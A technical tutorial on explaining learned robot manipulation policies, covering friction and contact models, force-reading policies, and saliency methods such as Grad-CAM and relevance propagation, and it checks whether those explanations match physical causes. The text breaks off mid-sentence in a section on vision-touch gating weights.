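# Explaining learned robot manipulation policies and checking the explanations against physical causes

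## Contact, force and what it means to explain a robot's controller

A robot manipulation policy is a learned function that maps a robot's sensor readings, and sometimes a written instruction, to the robot's next actions. Most current policies are neural networks, and many learned their task from recordings of a person steering the robot through it. Researchers use them for pushing, grasping, cutting, wiping and fitting parts together. Much of this work is contact-rich, meaning that success depends on the forces between the robot, its tool and the object. In these tasks, a robot that applies the wrong force fails even if its hand is in the right place.

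An explanation of a policy is an account of why it produced a particular action. It can be a heat map over the camera image, a score for each sensor, a sentence, or a quantity decoded from inside the network. Engineers want explanations because a policy that pushes with the right force for the wrong reason will fail when conditions change. Contact tasks are unusually good for checking explanations because engineers can directly measure physical causes such as a box's weight, unlike the cause of a film review's gloomy tone.

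### A policy that pushes a box

Suppose a robot arm holding a short vertical rod has to push a box across a table to a marked spot. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) describe equipment that would suit this task with little change, though they used it for inserting plugs, pressing buttons and wiping a board. Two cameras, one on the wrist and one beside the table, deliver images 15 times a second. Joint encoders supply proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint positions and velocities. A sensor between the wrist and gripper measures the wrench, the three forces and three torques at that point, 400 times a second. Other robots have force sensors at the base of each finger, or touch sensors spread over the fingertips.

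A measured wrench depends on more than the contact force. If the tip of the rod is 20 cm below the sensor and presses on the box with 6 newtons (N), the sensor registers 6 N along the line of the push and a torque of 1.2 newton-metres. The gripper's weight and the arm's acceleration add to both the force and the torque unless someone subtracts their effects.

The network takes in the latest images, the joint readings and a window of 27 wrench samples fifteen times a second. It outputs a short sequence of small hand displacements, measured in millimetres and degrees. This network is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy built on a model already trained on images and text. Smaller policies do the same job for a single task. Both kinds often generate a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step to suit the current observation.

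The motors still need torques, and these come from a low-level controller that runs 1,000 times a second. In this set-up it is an impedance controller, which makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper joined it to its target. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, give the law for a robot finger:

F = k(r − x) − bv

Here r is the target position, x the present position, v the velocity, k the stiffness of the imaginary spring and b its damping. In free air the hand travels to the target. If a box stands in the way and does not move, the hand stops short and pushes on it with a force of k times the remaining gap. With k at 300 N per metre, a target 2 cm beyond the face of the box produces a push of 6 N. So the same network output can produce a movement or a push, depending on what the hand is touching.

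When Chen and colleagues recorded people guiding a robot hand, pressing the finger lightly or firmly on a hard surface produced the same recorded position. Across six tasks, policies that learned to reproduce the recorded positions almost never succeeded. When the researchers moved each target position further into the surface, in proportion to the measured force, average success rose to 76 per cent.

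Control of this kind is compliant, meaning that contact forces alter the motion. An impedance controller complies without a force sensor because its imaginary spring gives way. Other compliant controllers measure the force and adjust the commanded motion in response. Hybrid force-position control, for instance, holds a set force along some axes (such as 10 N downwards) and follows a set path along the rest.

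Some of a robot's skill therefore comes from its controller. In trials by Parés-Morlans and colleagues, a VLA with no force input wiped the board successfully in all 40 attempts. The researchers credit the compliant controller, which kept the eraser against the surface without the policy reasoning about force. An explanation that credited the network with regulating the pressure would have identified the wrong component.

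### When the box moves

A level table holds up a box of mass m with a normal force equal to the box's weight, mg, where g is gravitational acceleration. Friction can resist a sideways push up to μ times the normal force, where μ is the friction coefficient of the two surfaces, so the box starts to move when the horizontal force reaches μmg. For a 2 kg box and a coefficient of 0.3, that is 5.9 N.

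Below the limit the box sticks, and friction matches the push exactly: push with 3 N and friction answers with 3 N. Above the limit it slips. Friction then stays at 5.9 N, and whatever is left over accelerates the box at F/m − μg. (This is the simplest form of the law. Real surfaces often take more force to start than to keep going.)

The starting force depends only on the product of mass and friction coefficient. A 3 kg box on a smoother table, with a coefficient of 0.2, also starts to move at 5.9 N. Under a push of 8 N, however, the lighter box accelerates at 1.06 metres per second squared and the heavier one at 0.7. A policy that pushes slowly and steadily gets nearly the same force reading from both boxes, so that reading is not enough to support the explanation that the policy "sensed the mass".

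In *Force Policy*, Fang, Tang and colleagues built a task on this threshold. The robot pushes a box against an object of about 20 kg, then tips the box upright against it. The heavy object slides at about 45 N, which implies a friction coefficient near 0.23, and the human demonstrators pushed with about 15 N. The distance the heavy object slid was therefore a crude measure of excess force. It averaged 1.25 cm under one policy that takes force as input and zero under the researchers' own policy. It was also zero under π0.5, a VLA that works from cameras alone. π0.5 completed the flip about half the time, compared with 95 per cent for the researchers' policy. If the heavy object doesn't move, we can conclude that the push stayed below about 45 N, but not that the policy measured force.

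Contact stiffness is the force a surface returns per unit of compression. When the controller's target is 2 cm inside the face of a rigid crate, the hand pushes with 6 N. If the side is padded with foam that has a stiffness of 300 N per metre, the same as the controller's spring, the foam compresses by 1 cm and the hand stops 1 cm short of its target. The push is then only 3 N, which is too little to move the 2 kg box.

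### Why contact is hard to model

Contact laws switch. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, set them out as pairs of quantities of which at least one must be zero. With N for the normal force, T for the size of the friction force and s for the sliding speed, the core conditions are:

gap ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, gap × N = 0

μN − T ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, (μN − T) × s = 0

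Two bodies press on each other only if they touch, and they slide only if friction has reached its limit. When they slide, friction acts against the motion. There is no state between rest and sliding, so a push of 5.8 N leaves the 2 kg box at rest, while a push of 6 N, almost the same input, moves it.

A graph of either condition contains a vertical stretch, which *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) describes as infinitely steep. At a gap of zero, the normal force can have any value from zero up, and at a speed of zero, friction can have any value up to its limit. This makes the equations harder to solve, and it also means that a camera can't determine the force in these cases. A picture of a rod touching a motionless box is as consistent with a push of 1 N as with one of 5 N.

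The properties that set the limits are also mostly invisible. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an image can show an object's shape while its mass, friction and contact state remain uncertain, and that a small push can reveal how the object responds to force. But force readings can be ambiguous too. Fang and colleagues found that the same local pattern of force and motion can come from a stiff constraint or from rubbing, so they had to use a language model to estimate which was more likely from the image and the task description.

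Robotics uses the friction law above because it is fairly simple to compute and, according to *Rapidly computable viscous friction and no-slip rigid contact models* (2015), "reasonably predictive". *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (Ma and Rodriguez, 2018) shows how far that holds, using records of a robot making runs of 2,000 identical pushes on surfaces of plywood and three plastics. The object's paths fan out into clusters and look random when plotted relative to its starting pose. Plotted relative to the table, they seldom cross, and how far the object turned is nearly a fixed function of the direction it faced at the start. Most of the apparent randomness came from leaving out that direction, since friction differed from one direction to another. On two of the plastics, wear probably added to the scatter.

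A single friction coefficient for a table is therefore an approximation, and anyone checking an explanation against it should measure it on the surface and in the direction of the actual push. A simulator avoids this variation but can introduce other errors. Beker and colleagues show that the simplified contact conditions in some widely used simulators can make objects lift off or creep. An explanation that agrees with such a simulator matches the simulator's contact law but may not match a real table.

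### Policies that read force

Cameras reveal little of this, so a growing group of policies takes force as an input. Chen and colleagues gave a small policy the force and torque at each fingertip, and its success at sliding a cube along a surface rose by 58.8 per cent over a version with the camera alone. A binary contact signal was generally no better than the camera alone. VLAs have incorporated force in several ways. In *FR-VLA* (2026), the network infers the phase of the task from the images and instruction, and the phase sets how much weight the wrench gets. That weight stayed high while the robot backed out a jammed plug, even though the wrench fell almost to zero. *VisForce* (2026) draws the present and desired fingertip forces onto the camera images. *FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a form of world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after given actions.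 This one forecasts the coming wrenches and corrects the motion using live force readings. Fang and colleagues split the work between a vision network that runs 5 times a second and a force network that runs 50 times a second and selects the axes for force control. *FD-VLA* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no force sensor. Its network infers a "force" signal from its other inputs, and the paper reports better results than with measured force.

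A policy can take force as an input without relying on it. Parés-Morlans and colleagues retrained three force-reading VLAs from the same starting model, replacing the wrench readings with random noise. Their own design's success rate fell sharply on two tasks, from 60 to 5 per cent at inserting a key and from 75 to 17.5 per cent at pressing a button. An earlier design, TA-VLA, showed no significant drop on any of the three tasks tested, but its success rates were only 15 to 30 per cent to begin with, so they had little room to fall. Because the noise was also present during training, the comparison measures what real force readings add to learning. It does not show how a network trained on real readings uses them in a particular push.

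### From the friction coefficient to the moving box

A chain of causes connects the box's physical properties to its motion, and an experimenter can measure or change each one of them.

| Link | In the box push | What an experimenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical parameter | mass 2 kg, friction coefficient 0.3 | weigh the box, drag it with a spring balance, change the load or the table top |
| Contact state | apart, sticking or slipping | track the rod and the box |
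| Sensor reading | wrench, joint positions, images | record it, alter it |
| Internal activation | the numbers in the network's layers | record them, decode them, overwrite them |
| Action | displacement of the hand's target | record it |
| Outcome | path of the box | measure it |

The controller sits between action and outcome. The chain is also a loop, because moving the box changes the contact state. The camera picks up colour, size and labels before the rod touches anything, so if heavy boxes happened to look different from light ones in the training recordings, the policy can choose an action based on appearance, without using the wrench.

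"The robot pushed harder because the box was heavy" combines a claim about the network with a claim about the world. The first is that a signal carrying information about weight entered through the sensors and changed the network's output. The second is that this box is heavy and that weight raises the force needed to slide it. An explanation like this can therefore be wrong about the steps inside the network, from sensor reading to action, or about the steps outside it, from mass and friction to the sensor and from the action to the box.

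An accurate explanation of a network may not be an accurate explanation of the physics. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about models in science. Two models can be equally reliable and have equally accurate explanations, even though only one of them mirrors the structure of the phenomenon. A scientist who happens to have that model and believes its explanation believes something true by luck. The remedy is to establish the facts about the phenomenon independently, which is easy when the robot is handling a box.

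### Plausible, faithful, physically correct

Explanations can be judged by three standards, which published work often conflates. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two of them for language models. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. For robots, the third standard is physical correctness, which is whether an explanation's claims about the world agree with the mechanics of the task.

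A contrived case shows how they differ. Suppose that every red box in the training recordings weighed 2 kg and every blue one 1 kg, and that the network learned to set a deeper target whenever the box is red. An experimenter then swaps the loads. The red box now slides at 2.9 N, but the robot pushes it with 6 N, and it shoots forward. Why did the robot push so hard?

The explanation "It felt that the box was heavy" is false, because the network's output did not depend on the wrench and the box is light. It is still plausible, and most onlookers would accept it, since it describes what a person would have done.

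The explanation "The box needs a hard push because it is red" is faithful if it states the rule that the network applies. It is still unconvincing, and it is physically wrong because the box's color does not affect the friction force, μmg.

"It measured the friction and ignored the width of the base, because a wider base does not make a box of the same weight harder to slide." The mechanics are right, at least under the simple friction law, though many people would find the remark odd because a wide box looks as if it should drag more. But the remark is a made-up account of this network.

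As in the red-box example, a policy may act on a cue that is not the physical cause, and a faithful explanation must then report the cue. Replacing "red" with "heavy" would make the physics more accurate but the explanation less faithful, and it would hide the one fact from which someone could have predicted the accident. Similarly, a faithful account of the "force" signal of Zhao and colleagues has to describe it as an estimate from other inputs, however well it works. Bad models can also have good explanations. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) tested verbal explanations of formulas that a program had fitted to data. Some formulas fitted poorly, accounting for as little as 12 per cent of the variation in one dataset, yet 90 per cent of the explanation runs on that dataset converged.

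The opposite error is to take agreement with physics as proof of faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a plausible and objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. A heat map that highlights the exact point where the rod touches the box is physically correct, but this doesn't show that the network relied on that point. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by correct answers that humans supply, because those answers describe what the model should do. They also rule out human opinion, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

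*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness indirectly, through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. A common proxy is to remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will pass every such test on every input, and they ask researchers to report degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of input. The box allows a proxy that film reviews do not, because an experimenter can change only its load or only its paint and compare the change in the robot's push with the change that μmg requires.

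## Saliency maps over force, motion and camera signals

A saliency map scores every input to a network by how much it contributed to one output. For the policy that pushes the box, a map might give the force along the push the highest score for the latest displacement. Robot researchers took these methods from image classification, where every input is a pixel and the output is a category score. Several of the difficulties below arise because the methods were designed for that setting.

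### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for making saliency maps from convolutional networks. Such a network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose features are the most abstract ones that still have a position in the image.

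The user picks one output y, such as the score for "dog". The method computes the gradient of y with respect to every entry of feature map A_k, which is the change in y per unit of change in that entry. Averaging over the Z positions in the grid gives each feature map a single weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

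L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose a network uses an image with one row for force and one for displacement to predict whether the pushed box is about to stop. Feature map 1 has the value 2 on the force row and 0 on the displacement row, and its weight is 0.5. Feature map 2 has the values 1 and 3 on those rows, and its weight is −0.2. The weighted sum is 0.8 on the force row and −0.6 on the displacement row. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so it highlights only force, even though displacement counted against the prediction almost as heavily as force counted for it.

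Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative part because in a photograph it probably belongs to some other object. They also describe a version with the gradients reversed, which marks the regions that count against the chosen category. To check faithfulness, they masked patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the score changed, and compared the result with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is weak agreement, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that sends gradients back to the pixels and discards the negative ones on the way. They concluded that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two.

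### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the output itself among the inputs. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, which is where *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts. If the output is Σ w_i x_i + b, then input i contributes w_i x_i, and there is nothing more to explain. A deep network has many layers, so the method repeats this division at each of them, working back from the output. Write R_j for the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij = x_i w_ij for what neuron i supplied to it. Neuron i then receives

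R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j

as *Combining 3D skeleton data and deep convolutional neural network for balance assessment* sets it out. The scores in each layer add up to the output, a property that *What is relevant in a text document?* describes as a conservation principle. A positive score supports the output and a negative one counts against it.

For example, a neuron might receive a joint velocity of −2 with a weight of −1.5, which contributes 3, and a joint position of 1 with a weight of −2, which contributes −2. The neuron's value is then 1. If its relevance is also 1, the velocity gets a score of 3 and the position a score of −2. Both scores are larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided, and they grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* limits this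 growth by adding a constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator, which here is the neuron's value. With ε at 1, the scores shrink to 1.5 and −1, but they now add up to 0.5 instead of the neuron's relevance of 1.

### Signs, units and thresholds

Pixel values and category scores can all be positive, but joint positions, velocities, forces and torques are centred on zero, and their sign gives a direction. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM can be applied to any differentiable output, which would include a displacement of the hand. But if the displacement is −3 mm, Grad-CAM keeps the features that would raise that number towards zero and discards the ones that produced the movement. The user first has to reverse the sign of the output, separately for each direction and each moment.

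Gradients also depend on the sensor's units. If an engineer switches a force sensor from newtons to millinewtons and rescales the network's first weights to match, the network computes the same output, but the gradient with respect to force becomes a thousand times smaller. Multiplying the gradient by the reading removes this dependence on units, and relevance scores do something similar. The product still depends on where the sensor's zero is set. If nobody subtracts a gripper weight of 10 N, the vertical force channel reads 10 N in free air, and the product shows that channel as an influence even though the hand is touching nothing.

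Contact can also make a gradient-based saliency map miss the cause of an outcome. Suppose a network has learned exactly that the 2 kg box starts to move at 5.9 N. At a push of 3 N, a small change in force does not change its prediction that the box will stay put. The gradient with respect to force is therefore zero, and the map gives force no saliency, even though the box is at rest only because the push is too weak.

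### Force and motion drawn as a picture

In *Interpretability in Contact-Rich Manipulation via Kinodynamic Images*, Mitsioni, Mänttäri and colleagues (2021) applied Grad-CAM to force data. They describe the paper as the first work on interpreting neural networks in contact-rich manipulation. Their networks predict whether a motion will have stopped a fraction of a second later. The networks are not policies, but a planner could use their predictions to change the motion before a knife jams.

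The input is an image with nine rows and ten columns. Three rows hold the hand's displacement along each axis, three hold the measured force, and three hold the controller's velocity command. Each column is one time step, so at 200 steps a second the image covers 50 milliseconds. Colour shows magnitude. Each filter runs along a single row, so every bright patch in the heat map belongs to one channel.

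Before training, the researchers rescale each row to the same range so that the network weights all channels equally. When the robot pushes a box along the y-axis, the force rows for the other two axes contain little except sensor noise, and the rescaling makes that noise as prominent as the push. For human viewers, the researchers draw a second picture in which all three force rows share one scale and the noise fades. The network never receives this version. If the saliency map highlights force along one of the other two axes, the map may be wrong, or the network may be using the amplified noise. The second picture hides the noise pattern that would help viewers tell which explanation is right.

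For the pushing data, the robot slid a 190 g box along a track, with added loads of up to 645 g, over cork, sandpaper, felt and two kinds of paper. The network predicted whether the box would still be moving a quarter of a second later. Its F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) were 0.97 for "moving" and 0.95 for "stopped". In the one transition the researchers show in detail, the map first highlights the force along the push and then the lack of displacement. The network detected the stop four blocks (about 0.2 seconds) late, and by then the map also highlighted displacement and force across the track. Mitsioni and colleagues interpret such maps as a warning that noise could mislead a model in use. The published analysis does not examine whether the score for force changed with the load or the surface, although both were known for every run.

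In the better-known cutting experiment, the robot sawed through courgettes, potatoes and carrots in 43 trials, moving the knife sideways along y while lowering it along z. Two of the networks had the same design and differed only in learning rate and in the random numbers used to start training. Their F1 scores on the test data were 0.85 and 0.85 for one, and 0.84 and 0.85 for the other. The researchers then counted which channel scored highest in each of about 2,800 predictions. In the first network's maps, downward displacement scored highest most often, whether the knife was moving or stuck. In the second network's maps, it did so only when the knife was moving. When the knife was stuck, the downward command scored highest most often, with some weight on the forces and the sawing motion. Mitsioni and colleagues prefer the second network because a knife usually has to break friction by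 sawing before it can slice.

That preference is reasonable and rests on mechanics, but the channels are less separate than they appear in the bar charts. The controller calculates its command from the measured force f, as u = K(f − f_r), where f_r is a reference force that depends on the position error and K is the compliance setting. A network that uses the downward command is therefore using downward force in another form, and two networks whose maps favour different rows may be using much the same information. Removing a channel and checking how the predictions changed would have helped to settle this, but the researchers didn't remove any.

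They also trained a network on potatoes and carrots alone and tested it on courgettes. Its F1 score was 0.91 for "moving" but only 0.55 for "stopped". According to the maps, most of the false alarms came from the downward command. Courgettes are easy to cut, so the researchers had used more aggressive strokes on them, which led to large commands. In a potato or carrot, a large command would probably have meant that the knife was stuck, which would explain why this cue failed on a softer vegetable.

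### Relevance in policies that output torque

*Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) explains actual policies. Each network reduces a camera image to a set of feature points, which are the image coordinates where its filters respond. It combines these points with the positions and velocities of the joints, and in one task also those of the hand, to output a torque for every motor. None of the policies takes force as an input, so a saliency map cannot attribute their outputs to a force reading. When a peg touches the rim of its hole, the contact can affect the network only through the image or the arm's motion.

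Their starting point is a variant of relevance propagation that keeps only positive weights, which works if all inputs are positive. In the example above it breaks down, because both weights are negative and the rule finds nothing to share out, although the velocity raised the neuron's value by 3. Kim and Choi flip the sign of each negative input together with its weights. This amounts to keeping every positive product:

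R_i = Σ_j (p_ij / Σ_i′ p_i′j) R_j, where p_ij = max(0, x_i w_ij)

The velocity now receives all the relevance and the position none. The method treats negative torques at the output in a similar way. Without this step, a hidden neuron that drives one motor forwards and another backwards could have near-zero relevance because the two amounts cancel. However, the map no longer shows the direction of the torque or which inputs opposed it.

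The same torque moves the hand further at some joints than at others, so Kim and Choi weight the relevance for each joint by

α_j ∝ Δp_j / τ_j

where Δp_j is how far the hand moves when torque τ_j acts alone. They calculate this from a model of the arm, and where no model is available they give all joints the same weight. The weighting suits reaching. A hand that presses on a rigid wall hardly moves, however large the torque, so a weighting by movement would discount the torques that matter most in contact.

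Kim and Choi trained the policies on three simulated tasks and one real-world task, in which a Baxter robot brought a block in its right hand to its left hand.

| Task | Arm | Camera image | Joint and hand readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | simulated, 2 joints | 20% | 80% |
| Peg insertion | simulated, 7 joints | 60% | 40% |
| Door opening | simulated, 7 joints | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching for the other hand | Baxter | 35% | 65% |

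The shares also change during a movement. In all four tasks, the image's share is high at the first step and then drops, while the share of joint position rises. This makes sense because each policy learned to copy a handful of planned trajectories. At the start, the joint readings are too similar to identify the right trajectory, but the image shows where the target is. Later, the arm's position is enough to identify the trajectory.

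In another run, Kim and Choi moved the target midway. The share for position fell at once and the shares for image and velocity rose, then the pattern reversed after several steps. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because they changed something in the world and the scores shifted in a sensible direction. They infer that velocity is responsible for large movements and position for fine ones. The velocity result could also have a simpler explanation. Relevance grows with the size of the reading, and an arm moves fast early on, slows near the target and speeds up again if the target jumps. The velocity share could therefore rise and fall with the arm's speed even if the network used velocity in the same way throughout.

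The heat maps over the image were less closely tied to relevant features. In the simulated reaching task, two feature points in empty parts of the picture scored high. In peg insertion, a point on top of the desk also scored high, and in door opening the irrelevant points scored higher than the relevant ones. All the policies still completed their tasks. Kim and Choi conclude that a policy can succeed without relying on the image features a person would consider relevant.

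A high score in these maps may also come from an input that does not make one action different from another. A stationary point on a desk has constant coordinates, and a constant input multiplied by a weight has the same effect as a fixed offset in the network. Covering the desk in the image might well disrupt the policy, but the high score would still not mean that the policy had used the desk to decide where to go.

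Kim and Choi acknowledge that there are no true relevance values to compare with. They therefore used two further methods, relative attributing propagation and guided backpropagation, and treated agreement among the three as support. The trends agreed, but the three methods can share an error because they all pass scores backwards through the same weights, and because Kim and Choi multiplied the guided backpropagation scores by the input to make them comparable with the others.

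### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests to catch one such error. In the first, they replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redraw the map at every stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot describe what the trained network learned. In the second, they shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised the wrong answers, and compare its maps with those of the properly trained network.

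Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. The maps had looked convincing because people expect a classifier to find its evidence at the edges of an object.

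Maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs. The network determined only the signs, and the outline came from the input, so someone judging by eye would have accepted the map.

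This matters for Kim and Choi's results because one of their three methods was guided backpropagation and the other two, as they point out, implicitly multiply a gradient by the input. One could check their results by feeding the recorded images and joint readings from one run to a copy of the policy with random weights. If the image share still began high and then fell, the curve would reflect the readings and not the learned policy. Mitsioni and colleagues have better support for their method, because they chose Grad-CAM partly for its performance in these tests.

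Later work has questioned how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images. It therefore trained networks on images containing more than one object, where only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object and produced maps clearly different from those of a random network, so the paper found no reason to prefer one method over the other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) largely supports the original finding, since every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. It also suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with what the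 network had learned.

The random-weights test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds low similarity between the maps before and after the weights are randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong region. Passing the test rules out only one reason to reject the map. The approach with built-in answers is more demanding, and it carries over well to robots. One could train one policy on recordings in which box colour alone determines how deep the target lies, train another on recordings in which only force does, and then check whether the maps distinguish the two policies.

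### Where a slipping fingertip should light up

For touch, mechanics provides something close to a right answer for checking a saliency map. When a soft fingertip holds an object and the object starts to pull sideways, the edge of the contact slips first. Pressure is highest at the centre of a dome-shaped contact and lowest at its edge, so the edge is the first part to reach its friction limit. The slipping region then spreads inwards until nothing sticks and the object slides. Engineers call the stage before full sliding incipient slip.

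A sensor that measures force at many points can follow this process. *Leveraging distributed contact force measurements for slip detection* (2021) compares the sideways force with the normal force at each point to find the points that contribute to slip. It then calculates the stick ratio, the share of the contact area that still holds, which commonly drops suddenly before the object slides. Learned detectors can also use the early signs. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuromorphic Incipient Slip Detection System using Papillae Morphology*, report 94.33 per cent accuracy in distinguishing no slip, incipient slip and full slip. In trials where gravity caused the slip, their system detected it at least 360 milliseconds before the object slid.

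Polak (2023), in *Explainable Neural Networks for Incipient Slip Sensing in Robot Tactile Learning*, a master's thesis, examined what such a network uses. The sensor was a soft dome with markers inside it and a camera that records how they shift. The network's task was to estimate the remaining safety margin:

Γ = (F* − F) / F*

F is the sideways load and F* is the largest load that friction can resist, which is the friction coefficient times the grip force. With a grip of 2 N and a coefficient of 0.5, F* is 1 N, so a load of 0.6 N leaves a margin of 40 per cent. Polak trained one network on raw camera images and another on difference images, made by subtracting the image taken before contact. He then drew saliency maps with Grad-CAM and two finer-grained methods, Integrated Gradients and Poly-CAM.

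To compare the methods, Polak deleted pixels in order of their score and measured how far the estimate moved. The deletion score is the square of one minus the change in Γ (as a fraction), so an estimate that jumps from 20 to 70 per cent scores 0.25, and lower is better. On difference images, the scores averaged over the whole deletion process were 0.20 for Poly-CAM, 0.27 for Integrated Gradients and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's score makes it look more faithful than it was, because deleting the regions it had highlighted barely changed the estimate. The score fell only later, when the procedure deleted the centre of the contact, which Grad-CAM had not marked. Grad-CAM had passed the random-weights tests on photographs, but its maps were unfaithful to this touch network. Polak says that two earlier tactile studies had used Grad-CAM pictures to confirm what their networks had learned.

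Polak lists weaknesses in the deletion test too. It fills the gaps with grey, which produces images unlike any in the training data. A difference image without markers also looks like a finger touching nothing, for which the network would probably give a margin of 100 per cent. Near full slip, deleting almost any visible marker should therefore raise the estimate, whether or not the map was right about which markers mattered. He recommends filling the gaps with the background colour instead, and stopping once the highlighted pixels are gone.

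A map that follows the slip should highlight the edge first and move towards the centre as the margin shrinks. The Poly-CAM maps for the difference-image network come fairly close. They highlight a marker above the centre when the margin is large and shift to the central one as full slip approaches. The maps for the raw-image network concentrate on the centre throughout, even when mechanics predicts slip at the edge. Polak nonetheless concludes that both networks agree with contact mechanics, arguing that the high pressure at the centre also gives the clearest signal there. His two arguments from mechanics predict different maps, one highlighting where slip happens and the other where the camera can best detect deformation. Unless the researcher chooses between them in advance, a bright edge and a bright centre both count as successes.

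The centre may also be a good place to estimate sideways load, because markers there shift as the load grows, before they slide. On a surface whose friction hardly varies, a network could estimate Γ from load and grip alone, without detecting slip. Its estimates would then be wrong on a wet surface, where the same deformation would leave a smaller margin. Polak found that the difference-image network's mean squared error was 2.8 times as high on wet objects as on dry ones. This is consistent with the network relying on load and grip but doesn't prove it, since water could affect the estimates in other ways. His maps don't show which explanation is right, because he drew them for 14 training trials in which the estimates were within 3 percentage points of the true value. It would be far more informative to compare maps for the wet failures with a measured pattern of sticking and slipping points.

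### What people can judge

Viewers tend to like saliency maps. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), Zuo, Khan and colleagues trained a separate network to draw maps for programs that play video games and drive a simulated car. They showed 63 people the maps and chosen actions for nine game situations, and asked whether the maps helped them understand the decisions. Over 89 per cent found them helpful, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they faithfully show how the programs chose their actions.

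Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people maps from two classifiers that had both labelled an image correctly, and asked which classifier seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the viewers favoured the more accurate classifier by 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. But Adebayo and colleagues later found that both kinds of map barely depend on what a network has learned. The two classifiers also had different architectures, which can alter a map even when the weights are random, so the viewers may have been responding to that difference rather than to what the networks had learned.

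Neither study tested whether people can tell when a policy relies on a misleading cue, such as the colour of a box when it should be using the weight. A suitable experiment would train some policies with a misleading cue and others without one, then have viewers use the saliency maps to judge which were which. How often viewers were right, and how often they wrongly flagged a sound policy, would matter more than how confident they were.

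Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to find a false cue in a classifier they had trained themselves. The classifier learned to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on other pictures from that search but reached only 82 per cent on a separate test. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the classifier was relying on gender. The researchers counted the training pictures and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They then added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures the same, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90 per cent.

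In that case, people formed the suspicion, and the count and the retraining provided evidence for it. People are good at noticing when a map highlights a desk, a hairstyle or a force at right angles to the push, and at thinking of why that could matter. They can also judge whether a map is readable. Polak found that Integrated Gradients maps of raw touch images were not. For the courgettes, the next step would be to test the suspicion by cutting some of them with the gentler strokes used on carrots. If the large commands caused the false alarms, the false alarms should become rarer.

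## Attention and gating weights between vision and touch

Many policies that read both cameras and force sensors combine the two using weights, which can look like an explanation of the policy's behavior. These weights are already part of the policy, whereas researchers compute a saliency map from outside it after training. The weight on touch often rises when the robot makes contact. In some policies, this rise can reasonably be interpreted as a sign that the policy has learned when to rely on touch. In others, the designers tied the weight to a contact detector, so it would have risen regardless of what the policy had learned.

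### How a policy mixes its sensors

The simplest way to combine vision and touch is concatenation. One encoder turns the images into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, another does the same for the force readings, and the rest of the network receives the two lists joined end to end. There is no single weight to plot, because any greater reliance on one list is spread across thousands of connections.

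A gate adds such a number. He, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *FoAR*, built a policy for wiping, peeling and chopping in which a small separate network estimates the probability φ that the robot is in contact or soon will be. The action then depends on

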